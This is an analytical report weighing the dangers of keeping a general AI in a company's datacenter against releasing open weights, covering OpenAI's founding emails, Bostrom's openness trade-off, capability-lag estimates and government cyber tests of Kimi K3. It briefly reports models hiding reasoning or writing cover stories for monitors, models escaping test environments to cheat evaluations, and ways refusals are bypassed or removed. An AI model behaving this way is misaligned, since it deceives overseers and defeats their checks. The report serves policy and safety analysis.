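# Is a General AI Kept in a Company's Datacenter More Dangerous Than One Released Openly?

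## What it means to keep an AI inside a datacenter or to release it

A company that has trained a powerful AI model can keep it on machines that the company or its cloud provider controls, and let other people use it from there or not at all. Or it can publish the model's files, which anyone can then download and run. This report considers a general AI, a single model that writes software, works on mathematics and answers medical questions. It can also act as an agent, working on a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The dangers of publishing such a model are fairly easy to see, since criminals can download it too. It is less obvious whether keeping it in a datacenter creates dangers that publication would avoid.

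By late 2026 the question had become practical. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, hold models far more powerful than any they have released. Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Other companies, most of them Chinese, publish models that trail the best commercial ones by months.

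### Weights, training and running

A model of this kind is in effect a very long calculation. The computer converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and predicts the next fragment of text. It then appends that fragment and repeats the calculation. The weights, or parameters, are the learned numbers that the calculation applies to its input, and they determine what the model can do. *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published for download, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

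Training sets the model's weights. The developer starts with random values, has the model predict text, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. After a great many of these steps, the developer usually adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Training at the frontier, the level of the most capable models at a given time, uses a great many specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips and does not change the weights.

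Training a model produces a file of weights, and a copy of that file works as well as the original. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without asking its developer, and can train it further to change how it behaves. People who use a model over the internet don't get the weights; they send requests to the host's machines and receive answers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used both kinds of access for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by sending questions to cloud services. For GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers without going through Z.ai.

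Whether a model is kept in a datacenter or released also affects its safeguards against harmful use. Developers train some safeguards into the model, so that it refuses certain requests. Others, such as filters on inputs and outputs or checks on account holders, run on the host's machines and are not included with the weights. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but a person who has the weights can often remove them with little effort.

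Releasing a model's weights makes it open-weight, but not necessarily open source. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves "open source" for models whose developers also publish the training data and code, so that others can replicate the work. Hardly any prominent model meets that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the account of training data that the usual definition of open source requires. The weights are what matter for the dangers discussed here, because they are enough to run and alter a model.

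### Four arrangements, from least to most access

In the first three arrangements below, the model is confined, meaning that its weights stay on hardware that the developer or its cloud provider controls, no matter who is allowed to use the model.

| Arrangement | Who can use it | Who can watch its use | Who can change it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-only | The developer's staff and the agents they run | The developer | The developer, often including individual staff | The developer |
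| Shared with chosen partners | Staff and selected organisations | The developer; each partner sees its own use | The developer | The developer |
| Hosted for the public | Anyone whom the host accepts as a customer | The host | The host | The host |
| Open-weight | Anyone with enough hardware | Whoever runs a given copy | Anyone who has a copy | Nobody |

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes internal-only use from development because the system is already doing work for the company. The paper also finds that internal systems often run with fewer safeguards than public ones. For research, companies use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and they may allow a model to edit the company's code, launch training runs or call on other AI systems. Companies accept more risk in exchange for better performance because the users are employees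 and the company controls the environment. Since no customer needs a stable version, the system can also change continuously, without fixed releases at which someone might stop and inspect it.

Anthropic chose the partner arrangement in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave trusted security teams access to the model to get a head start over attackers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's own researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that these teams found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Under this arrangement, the developer keeps every control that a host has and also picks the users, while people without an invitation can neither use the model nor test Anthropic's claims about it.

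A public host gives up that selection but keeps its other controls. It can log requests, block some of them, ban customers, fix a safeguard after someone finds a way around it, and take the model offline. Thousands of customers also produce complaints, research and press coverage, which the first arrangement does not. The host's control has drawbacks for customers, because their data pass through its machines and the model they have built a product on may change or disappear.

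Open release permanently ends these powers. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible when a model has dangerous abilities. AISI also lists benefits: private hosting, adaptation to special tasks, safety research that needs access to the weights, and a model to build on that no provider can alter or retire. Z.ai and others also host their open-weight models and can filter requests on their own servers, but users can avoid the filters by running a copy elsewhere. The largest open-weight models need more than a home computer. However, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an August 2025 finding in *Open-weight models* that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year.

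The word "confined" describes where a model's weights are. Confinement restricts who can command the model but does not by itself limit how far the model's actions reach. An agent whose weights never leave the datacenter can still send commands across a network to machines elsewhere, if its operators permit that or fail to prevent it. The models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were unreleased.

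### Five routes to harm

The most familiar route is misuse by outsiders, in which someone with no tie to the developer uses the model to attack computers, for example, or to help build a weapon. A host has ways to stop this that a publisher lacks. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sells a competing product, so the comparison needs support from other sources, and government testers provide some. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and it refused none of them. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused a task, AISI simply repeated the request a few times.

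Insider misuse is harmful use by people within the company that controls the model. Kwon and Casper point out that an employee with the right permissions could redirect an internal system toward harmful goals. An employee might also do this by accident, through badly written instructions. An executive could redirect the system with more authority and less chance of objection. If the company has the only model of that strength, outsiders have no equal model to use for defence.

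Loss of control means that an AI acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot promptly stop. The cause researchers fear most is misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Reinforcement learning can produce misalignment, because a model rewarded for passing a test may learn to cheat on it. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people who monitor them. Loss of control could happen under any of the four arrangements. A confined model at least has one operator who can try to switch it off, whereas copies of an open-weight model have many operators, none of whom can switch off every copy. But companies tend to give their strongest models the widest permissions inside their own datacenters.

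A hosted model can be stolen or copied. An intruder can steal the weights and run the model in an unknown location without the host's filters. A competitor can copy part of the model's ability without taking the weights, by training its own model on the hosted model's outputs, a method called distillation. Dependence on a supplier is a risk even when nobody does anything wrong. A hospital or government that relies on a hosted model is exposed to whatever the host decides, or is forced to accept, about price, behaviour and access.

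### When a danger is distinctive of confinement

These harms can be "distinctive" of confinement to three degrees. In the strongest sense, the harm is possible only under confinement. Theft of weights is a clear case, since anyone can download openly released weights for free.

In a middle sense, confinement makes a harm more likely, though the harm could also occur without it. Insider misuse is one example, because exclusive possession makes it more tempting and harder for others to resist. An open-weight developer's staff can misuse their model too, but after release they have no advantage over anyone else who runs it. Dependence on a provider is another example. A customer who rents an open-weight model can also lose the hosting firm, but can take the same weights to another.

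In the weakest sense, the harm is no more likely, but outsiders have more trouble noticing it. Kwon and Casper argue this about internal-only models. Regulators cannot independently find out which such systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them, whereas American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. Their argument does not extend to every confined model, because thousands of people observe a hosted one. Anyone can examine an open-weight model, but nobody can see what its users do with it on private machines, whereas a host can see how people use its model.

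A fair test of these claims has to hold ability constant. The most able models are all confined at present, so someone who only counted alarming incidents would attribute to confinement what may be an effect of ability. How much this matters depends on how much confined and released models differ in ability.

### How far open-weight models lag

The capability lag is how many months the best open-weight models are behind the best closed models, whose weights are private. Epoch AI measured it with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months, up from about three in its earlier study covering 2023 to 2025.

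"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch AI re-estimated its index on many random resamples of the scores, and counted an open-weight model as matching an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months.

Whether a test is public or private matters even more. A comparison of 17 benchmarks, also from 2026, measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. The delay was about four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are not available to developers. This is probably because developers of open-weight models tune them harder to public tests or let test questions slip into the training data. CAISI's scores fit this pattern. On a public set of programming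 problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, six points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private programming test built by CAISI, it scored 42%, against 78% for GPT-5.5. The private figure may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because evaluators often run open-weight models through outside hosting firms, which can degrade them slightly. Still, the longer estimate is probably the better guide for unfamiliar work. CAISI's overall measure, which mixes public and private tests, placed GLM-5.2 six months behind. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the larger gap for a slightly earlier model.

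The newest general figure is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and counted back from the day a model's weights became public to the release of the first publicly available closed model with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither it nor the older closed model had changed. An open-weight model's lag is smallest on release day and grows daily until the next release. Epoch AI's average includes those waits, which partly explains why it is four months rather than two. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

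Estimates of the lag agree more closely for cyberattacks, where it is also the time defenders have to prepare. In July 2026, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry estimated six to seven months for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Most recently, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the November weights performed comparably to a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, a lag of about five months.

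All these estimates leave out models that outsiders cannot test. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Epoch AI says its figure may be too low partly because of unreleased models. Any period of private use adds to the lag. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling access to it, and an open-weight equivalent appears four months after that, the company has had the ability for seven months before anyone could download it.

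## The early argument: OpenAI's founding and its critics

OpenAI began in 2015 partly because its founders feared that one company would get a long head start. Google looked most likely to build the first general AI, since it owned DeepMind, a London laboratory with that goal. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the email, drawing on Musk's later lawsuit against the company. In June Altman proposed a laboratory that would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", by which he meant the distributed future that seemed safest to him.

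That December, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit with a billion dollars in pledges. It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", and promised to share any patents and encourage its researchers to publish papers and code. The announcement did not mention model weights. At the time, openness mostly meant publishing research that other laboratories could use to build their own models.

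### How open OpenAI meant to be

The founders had exceptions in mind from the start. In November 2015 Altman planned bylaws requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the day after the announcement, quotes OpenAI's website as promising distribution as broad "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's site lacks the word "safely".

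The founders discussed the limits of openness more fully in January 2016. Someone had emailed Musk a link to a critical essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, warning that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might increase the danger. The compilation of emails hides the sender's name, but the court document reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) names Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that if AI advanced very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, Sutskever wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from the finished AI, and thought OpenAI could keep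 the science to itself, to which Musk answered "Yup".

OpenAI (2024) published this exchange to show that Musk had never thought the mission required open-sourcing general AI. The emails support that claim, but OpenAI ended its quotation just before Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes". Openness was partly a way to hire researchers, who like to publish. The court never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises, because in May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the claims (Fortune, 2026).

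### Many holders who check one another

The founders' case for wide distribution started from Altman's premise that somebody will build a general AI. If only one holder has it, nobody else has anything comparable to resist with, which is dangerous if the holder has bad aims or loses control of the AI. If many people have AIs of similar strength, those who want to prevent harm can use theirs against those who want to cause it. Most people mean well, so the defenders should outnumber the attackers. The founders therefore thought the safest course was to give AI to as many people as possible.

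Altman made this argument in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, who asked whether OpenAI would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that humans already use their collective force to contain bad people, and that "many, many AIs" would do the same. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's technology chief, was more cautious in answers drafted for a magazine's fact checker in March 2016. He wrote that agents could keep a bad actor in check if there were many of them "with about the same capabilities".

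That condition is demanding, and the argument depends on others. The holders must be able to control their own AIs. Defenders must be able to stop an attack in time, because outnumbering the attackers doesn't help if a single attack can do irreparable damage.

OpenAI was set up to keep one rival from controlling AI alone, but two of its founders soon worried that a third could gain that control through OpenAI itself. OpenAI says that in 2017 Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever objected to "a structure where you could become a dictator", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Musk left in February 2018. Any model kept inside one company carries the same risk that one person will gain control of it.

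### Alexander's objection: speed and control

Hassabis sent Musk *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay Alexander had published on Slate Star Codex six days after OpenAI's announcement. Alexander accepts that the founders' plan makes sense if AI improves slowly and people can control it. Many AIs of similar strength would then coexist, and the main worry would be who owns them. He argues that neither slow progress nor human control is safe to assume.

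AI might improve in a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump from weak to superhuman ability. Alexander points out that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to spear-carrying hominids, but only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. If AI develops in a similar way, the first group to make the jump will be far ahead before anyone else can use the published work to build an AI that could counter theirs. The other doubt is whether anyone could control a superhuman AI. A program does what its programmers wrote, which may differ from what they meant, and a sufficiently capable AI might resist correction.

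Alexander combines the two doubts in a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests. Dr. Amoral's method is faster, so Dr. Good can win only with a large head start, for example because the best researchers have joined the careful team. If Dr. Good publishes the work before finishing the tests, Dr. Amoral can download it and run it at once, so under full openness the least careful person able to use the work decides for everyone how soon the AI is run.

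In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, the AI researcher Bill Hibbard (2016) disputed this picture. He expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing resources. If so, a careless individual could not download the plans and switch on a superhuman machine. But the same requirement would also weaken the founders' case, because plans that only the owners of huge computers can use do not give everyone access to AI.

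Alexander is less persuasive on monopoly. He compares a dominant AI company with Microsoft, which competitors overtook, and expects governments to break up any firm that grows too strong. But a government would have to notice in time, which is doubtful because, as Kwon and Casper found, regulators cannot independently learn what a company's internal-only models can do. Alexander also thinks even a world run by Google would be a much smaller evil than human extinction, but that comparison leaves out how likely each outcome is.

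### Bostrom's trade-off

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the question more systematically in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which separates two problems. The control problem is how to make an AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get those who hold AI to use it for the common good. Bostrom uses "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific insights promptly.

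This kind of openness shrinks the leader's margin, because developers with the same algorithms differ only in computing power and data. A small group is then less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, which helps with one part of the political problem. But openness also makes AI harder to control, because a leader with a narrow margin cannot stop to finish safety work, or accept a safety measure that makes its AI slower, without losing first place to someone less careful. Having more rivals close behind also makes it more likely that at least one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

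In a simple example, one leader is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival, another is 2 months ahead of its own, and the rivals advance at a steady pace. Bostrom imagines control work that takes six months and can begin only once the rest of the AI is finished.

| | Leader 12 months ahead | Leader 2 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Position after stopping six months for control work | 6 months ahead | 4 months behind |
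| Time until the rival catches up, if safety measures halve the leader's speed | 24 months | 4 months |
| Time as sole holder, if the leader does not stop | 12 months | 2 months |

The first two rows favour the long lead. Its drawback, in the last row, is that for up to a year nobody else has an AI strong enough to check the leader's. The lead gives the leader time to pause, but the leader may use that time to gain power or get further ahead. Publication moves a developer from the left column towards the right. Publishing research shortens its lead on the next model, and publishing the weights also lets others have the current one.

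Bostrom also questions whether having many holders would protect anyone. With some technologies, attack may be much easier than defence. His example is an engineered microbe that is cheap to make and prohibitively expensive to guard against. If each holder has an independent 1% chance of releasing the microbe in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% with ten holders and 63% with a hundred. Well-meaning holders cannot undo the release. A population of AIs might not restrain a dangerous member either. If developers build on the same published code, their AIs may all have the same flaw, and copies of a single set of open weights would be even more alike.

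Openness has advantages for control as well. Outside researchers may be less inclined than a developer to believe its AI is safe, and rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to race. Bostrom therefore favours openness about safety techniques, goals and plans. But he thinks openness about code and science is probably a net loss for anyone whose priority is avoiding extinction, because it removes the option to slow down. Openness might be harmless early on if a developer can close later, but a developer who keeps that option has made no credible promise to share. OpenAI's founders had kept that option in their emails of January 2016.

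### GPT-2, a trial of holding back

In February 2019, OpenAI publicly withheld a model over fears of misuse for the first time. The model, GPT-2, had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cites "malicious applications" as the reason for withholding the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the intervals allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

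Before the full version of GPT-2 was released, OpenAI and its partners studied the model's risks. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version before it. OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the full model. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though it acknowledged it could not know of every threat.

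Academic language researchers were largely hostile to the original decision, according to Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. Some thought the model was nothing special. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the exercise to MIT Technology Review as a way to set precedents for higher-stakes research.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 showed that a developer can delay only its own copy of a model. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. Nobody had yet published a full-size model, partly because some laboratories also chose to hold back. In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI had a short lead, and the pause depended on its rivals' restraint. GPT-2 was also too weak for the episode to show what would happen with a model that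 could do serious damage.

### Howard's case for openness in 2023

Four years later, OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 as a hosted model and kept its weights private. A group of researchers, many of them connected to OpenAI and Google, proposed safety standards and possibly licences for developers of the most capable models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, feared that such laws would make the concentration of power permanent. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never cause harm. If a regulator demands that guarantee, companies can only keep the model private and offer the public a restricted service.

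When a general AI is kept in a company's datacenter, people inside the company have far more power than its customers. They can study the weights, train the model further and use it to build a better one, so their advantage grows. Everyone who wants power then has a reason to steal the weights, bribe someone who has them or take over the company. Howard's remedy, which resembles that of OpenAI's founders, is to give many people full access. Howard argues that most people are not bad actors, and that a whole society of experts would find and counter threats better than a few people at one firm.

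This argument shows that what OpenAI meant by distribution was ambiguous. OpenAI points to the hundreds of millions of people who use its free service. They share in the benefits, as Sutskever had proposed in 2016, but they cannot check OpenAI's power, because it decides what the service will do for them. The founders' argument depends on people having AIs that no one else can restrict or switch off, and open weights come much closer to that.

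Howard's answer to the problem of easy attacks is weaker. Howard argues that if AI can find ways to exploit infrastructure, it can also help defenders find what needs protection. But finding a weakness takes less time than repairing it everywhere. Howard concedes that securing every machine able to print dangerous DNA would be "a big job", but says it would be a smaller one than policing the world's computers.

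### Premises that have changed since

The monopoly that the founders feared has not formed. In 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's xAI had all released new models within a month. A few companies compete closely, and most of them keep their best weights private. This gives them a lead over open-weight developers but a much smaller one over each other, so they may have too little time to pause, as Bostrom feared. The public still lacks the equal access that openness was supposed to provide.

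The cost of building a leading model has changed what openness gives outsiders. Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million, but by early 2017, according to OpenAI's 2024 account, the founders had realised that a general AI would require billions of dollars a year. Hibbard was right about the computing power, because a published paper no longer equips an ordinary laboratory to build a leading model. Outsiders can run models whose weights are published, but the best of these trail the leading models by months, so their users do not have the "about the same capabilities" that Brockman's argument required.

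AI has not jumped from the intelligence of a cow to superhuman ability within a month, as Alexander described. The seven years and many models between GPT-2 and the systems of 2026 gave competitors time to appear, which favours the founders' side. However, Howard's assurance that "we have time" is much less convincing now, because it relied on a forecast of less than a 1% chance of transformative general AI by 2043.

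Howard also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Weights are inert on their own, but developers run their models to test them. In 2026, two of OpenAI's unreleased models escaped from an isolated test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an internal evaluation.

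## Kimi K3: a near-frontier model anyone can download

In July 2026 the public came closer to the equal access that OpenAI's founders had wanted. On 16 July Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 was weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it considered the most powerful closed models.

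K3 trailed Fable 5 by more on some tests than on others. On DeepSWE, a set of software-engineering tasks, K3 scored 67.5, against 70 for Fable 5, 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 46.2 for GLM-5.2. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5 and Fable 5 scored 53.3. Moonshot ran many of these tests itself, and Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspected that the company had tuned K3 to well-known benchmarks and somewhat weakened its general ability by doing so.

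Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, thought the release mattered anyway. Most AI safety proposals assume that a few companies run the powerful models, so a government can make those companies filter requests and check their customers. Clark argued that publishing K3's weights would make that assumption false, though it would also set off a boom in new businesses. Moonshot published the weights on schedule, under a licence that *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes as restrictive. Such a licence can restrain companies with assets to lose, but not criminals who ignore it.

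### The joint British and American test

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. The two institutes tested K3 while it was still a hosted model, so Moonshot could have changed its plans in response. The hosting arrangements limited them to a small set of tests, and they called the results preliminary.

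The first test, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can build an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to carry out an attack. Carnegie Mellon University assembled it from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model is told about each flaw and gets credit for each stage it reaches. The early stages include making the browser crash, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

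The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and works without human help.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks reaching arbitrary code execution | Not reported | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
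| Average progress through the simulated network | Step 11 of 32 | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network in ten attempts | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The 76% comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), which gives the average for leading American models without naming them. K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but clearly worse than the closed models. The gap between K3 and the closed models was largest at the top of the scale, where the closed models took over the target in about half of the tasks and K3 never did.

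K3's one complete attack is harder to interpret. AISI and CAISI concluded from it that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gives it access and tells it to. An attacker can try many times, and if each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. But the 10% comes from one success in ten attempts, so it is a very rough estimate. The simulation was also lenient. It had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately built in a path to the goal. On a real network, the first few failures might alert the owner.

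*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a report on separate tests by the security company Irregular, found that K3 recovered from failed approaches and kept track of long attacks more consistently than GLM-5.2. In Irregular's vulnerability research tests, however, K3 did useful work but never achieved a confirmed security impact. This is consistent with the ExploitBench result, where K3 made progress on many flaws but could not complete the most serious attack.

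AISI and CAISI tested the closed models with their hosts' safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but customers get versions with the safeguards on. The comparison therefore shows which models are more capable, but not which would be more useful to a criminal. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in these tests, so a criminal could use all of its ability. To get more from a closed model, the criminal would first have to defeat the host's safeguards. The closed models' full ability was available mainly to people inside the companies and to anyone who could steal the weights.

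### What a host can do and a publisher cannot

A host's filters and account checks run on its own machines and do not come with the weights, so someone who downloads K3 can run it without a filter, an account or a log. A filter is often a smaller AI model that reads the request before the main model does, and another can read the answer before the customer sees it. The host can also compare an account's requests over weeks, which helps it notice an attacker who has split a job into harmless-looking pieces.

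Filters also interrupt legitimate work. When Anthropic's safeguards stop a request to Fable 5, a weaker Claude model can answer instead. *Kimi K3*, the description Moonshot AI published with the weights, reports that this happened on 13 of 80 tasks in Moonshot's coding test, and that Fable 5 refused one more. OpenAI's cyber safeguard caught 10 of the 80 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol. A few interruptions were to be expected, since the test includes some security tasks. But on SWE-Marathon, a general software-engineering test, the weaker model replaced Fable 5 on 35% of tasks, which may have lowered Fable 5's score. A programmer who often runs into such filters has a good reason to prefer a model like K3, regardless of its safeguards.

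A host can also withdraw a model that misbehaves. Moonshot warned at launch that K3 might make "unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when instructions were unclear. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. So open-weight models can also escape their limits. Moonshot could retrain K3 or take its own service offline, but it could not correct or remove the copies that other people had downloaded.

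### Removing trained refusals

A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but people who have the weights can remove those refusals. Researchers have done this with Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters. Removing refusals can damage a model's other abilities, and when K3's weights came out, nobody outside Moonshot knew how well its refusals would resist removal or how well its other abilities would survive it.

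In July 2026 counter-terrorism researchers asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for help with terrorist activities. They asked each question once and used no tricks to get past a refusal. About a third of the nearly 2,500 answers they graded gave real help beyond what a web search would have found. Two of the models were copies from which somebody had removed the safety training, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

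Unaltered open-weight models did not always do worse than closed ones. The two safest models in the test were Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. An open-weight developer can evidently train a model to refuse as reliably as a closed developer can, but it cannot make the refusals last once other people have the weights.

Refusals were also unreliable in models that nobody had altered. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when requests with the same technical content were presented as research. A model can't check this claim from the text alone, but a company that hosts a model can ask for proof of identity and open the more sensitive functions only to customers who provide it.

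These figures measure willingness to help rather than ability. A weak model with no refusals may give confident but wrong instructions, and two altered models are too few to show what would happen with one as large as K3. Whether alteration would make K3 more willing to help matters little for cyberattacks, because K3 attempted the attacks in the joint test unaltered.

### Filtering the training data: Kimi K3.1 Pro

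Since others can remove a model's refusals, a developer might try to keep the model from learning the dangerous skill by taking the relevant material out of the training data. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October 2026 and released as weights on 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from both the training texts and the reinforcement-learning tasks, but kept general programming. The company said it did not want to publish weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

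The Chinese government may also have influenced the decision. A week earlier, it had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities.

To measure the effect of the filtering, Moonshot trained a similar version of K3.1 Pro without it, then tested both versions on its own set of tasks that involve finding and exploiting software flaws. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The original K3 had solved 33.3%.

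The filtering did make a difference on this test, because the released version failed twice as many tasks as the unfiltered one. But even the filtered K3.1 Pro was a much better attacker than K3. Without filtering, the upgrade from K3 to K3.1 Pro would have raised the score by 57 points, and filtering removed less than 10 of those, about a sixth. Moonshot's aim was also permissive, because a developer that promises only to stay below the strongest existing model can publish more dangerous weights every time a competitor moves ahead. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, for example, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, above the filtered K3.1 Pro and below the unfiltered one.

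So much ability probably remained in part because attacking software draws on ordinary programming skills. A model that can understand a large program and find out why it crashes has learned much of what writing an exploit requires, and Moonshot had worked to improve those skills.

The timing of the filtering probably mattered as well. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the new model is K3 with much more post-training, which is the training that follows the initial training on text (pretraining). K3 had therefore finished pretraining before Moonshot started work on K3.1 Pro, and leaving hacking material out of the later training would not erase what K3 had already learned.

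Research on small models suggests that filtering works best from the start of pretraining. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. They removed medical material from the training data and measured how well the models handled medical text. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, and for the largest ones the effect was like cutting the computing power spent learning medicine by a factor of 7,000. Removing individual words and fragments did less damage to other knowledge than removing whole documents.

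A person with the weights can still try to teach the missing subject back. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) studied how much extra training this takes, again with medicine as the stand-in. Others can quickly restore a subject that a developer made a normally trained model "unlearn". Filtering the subject out before pretraining is harder to reverse. They made relearning harder still by training the model to be bad at predicting medical text while it learned everything else. To catch up with a model trained on unfiltered data, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

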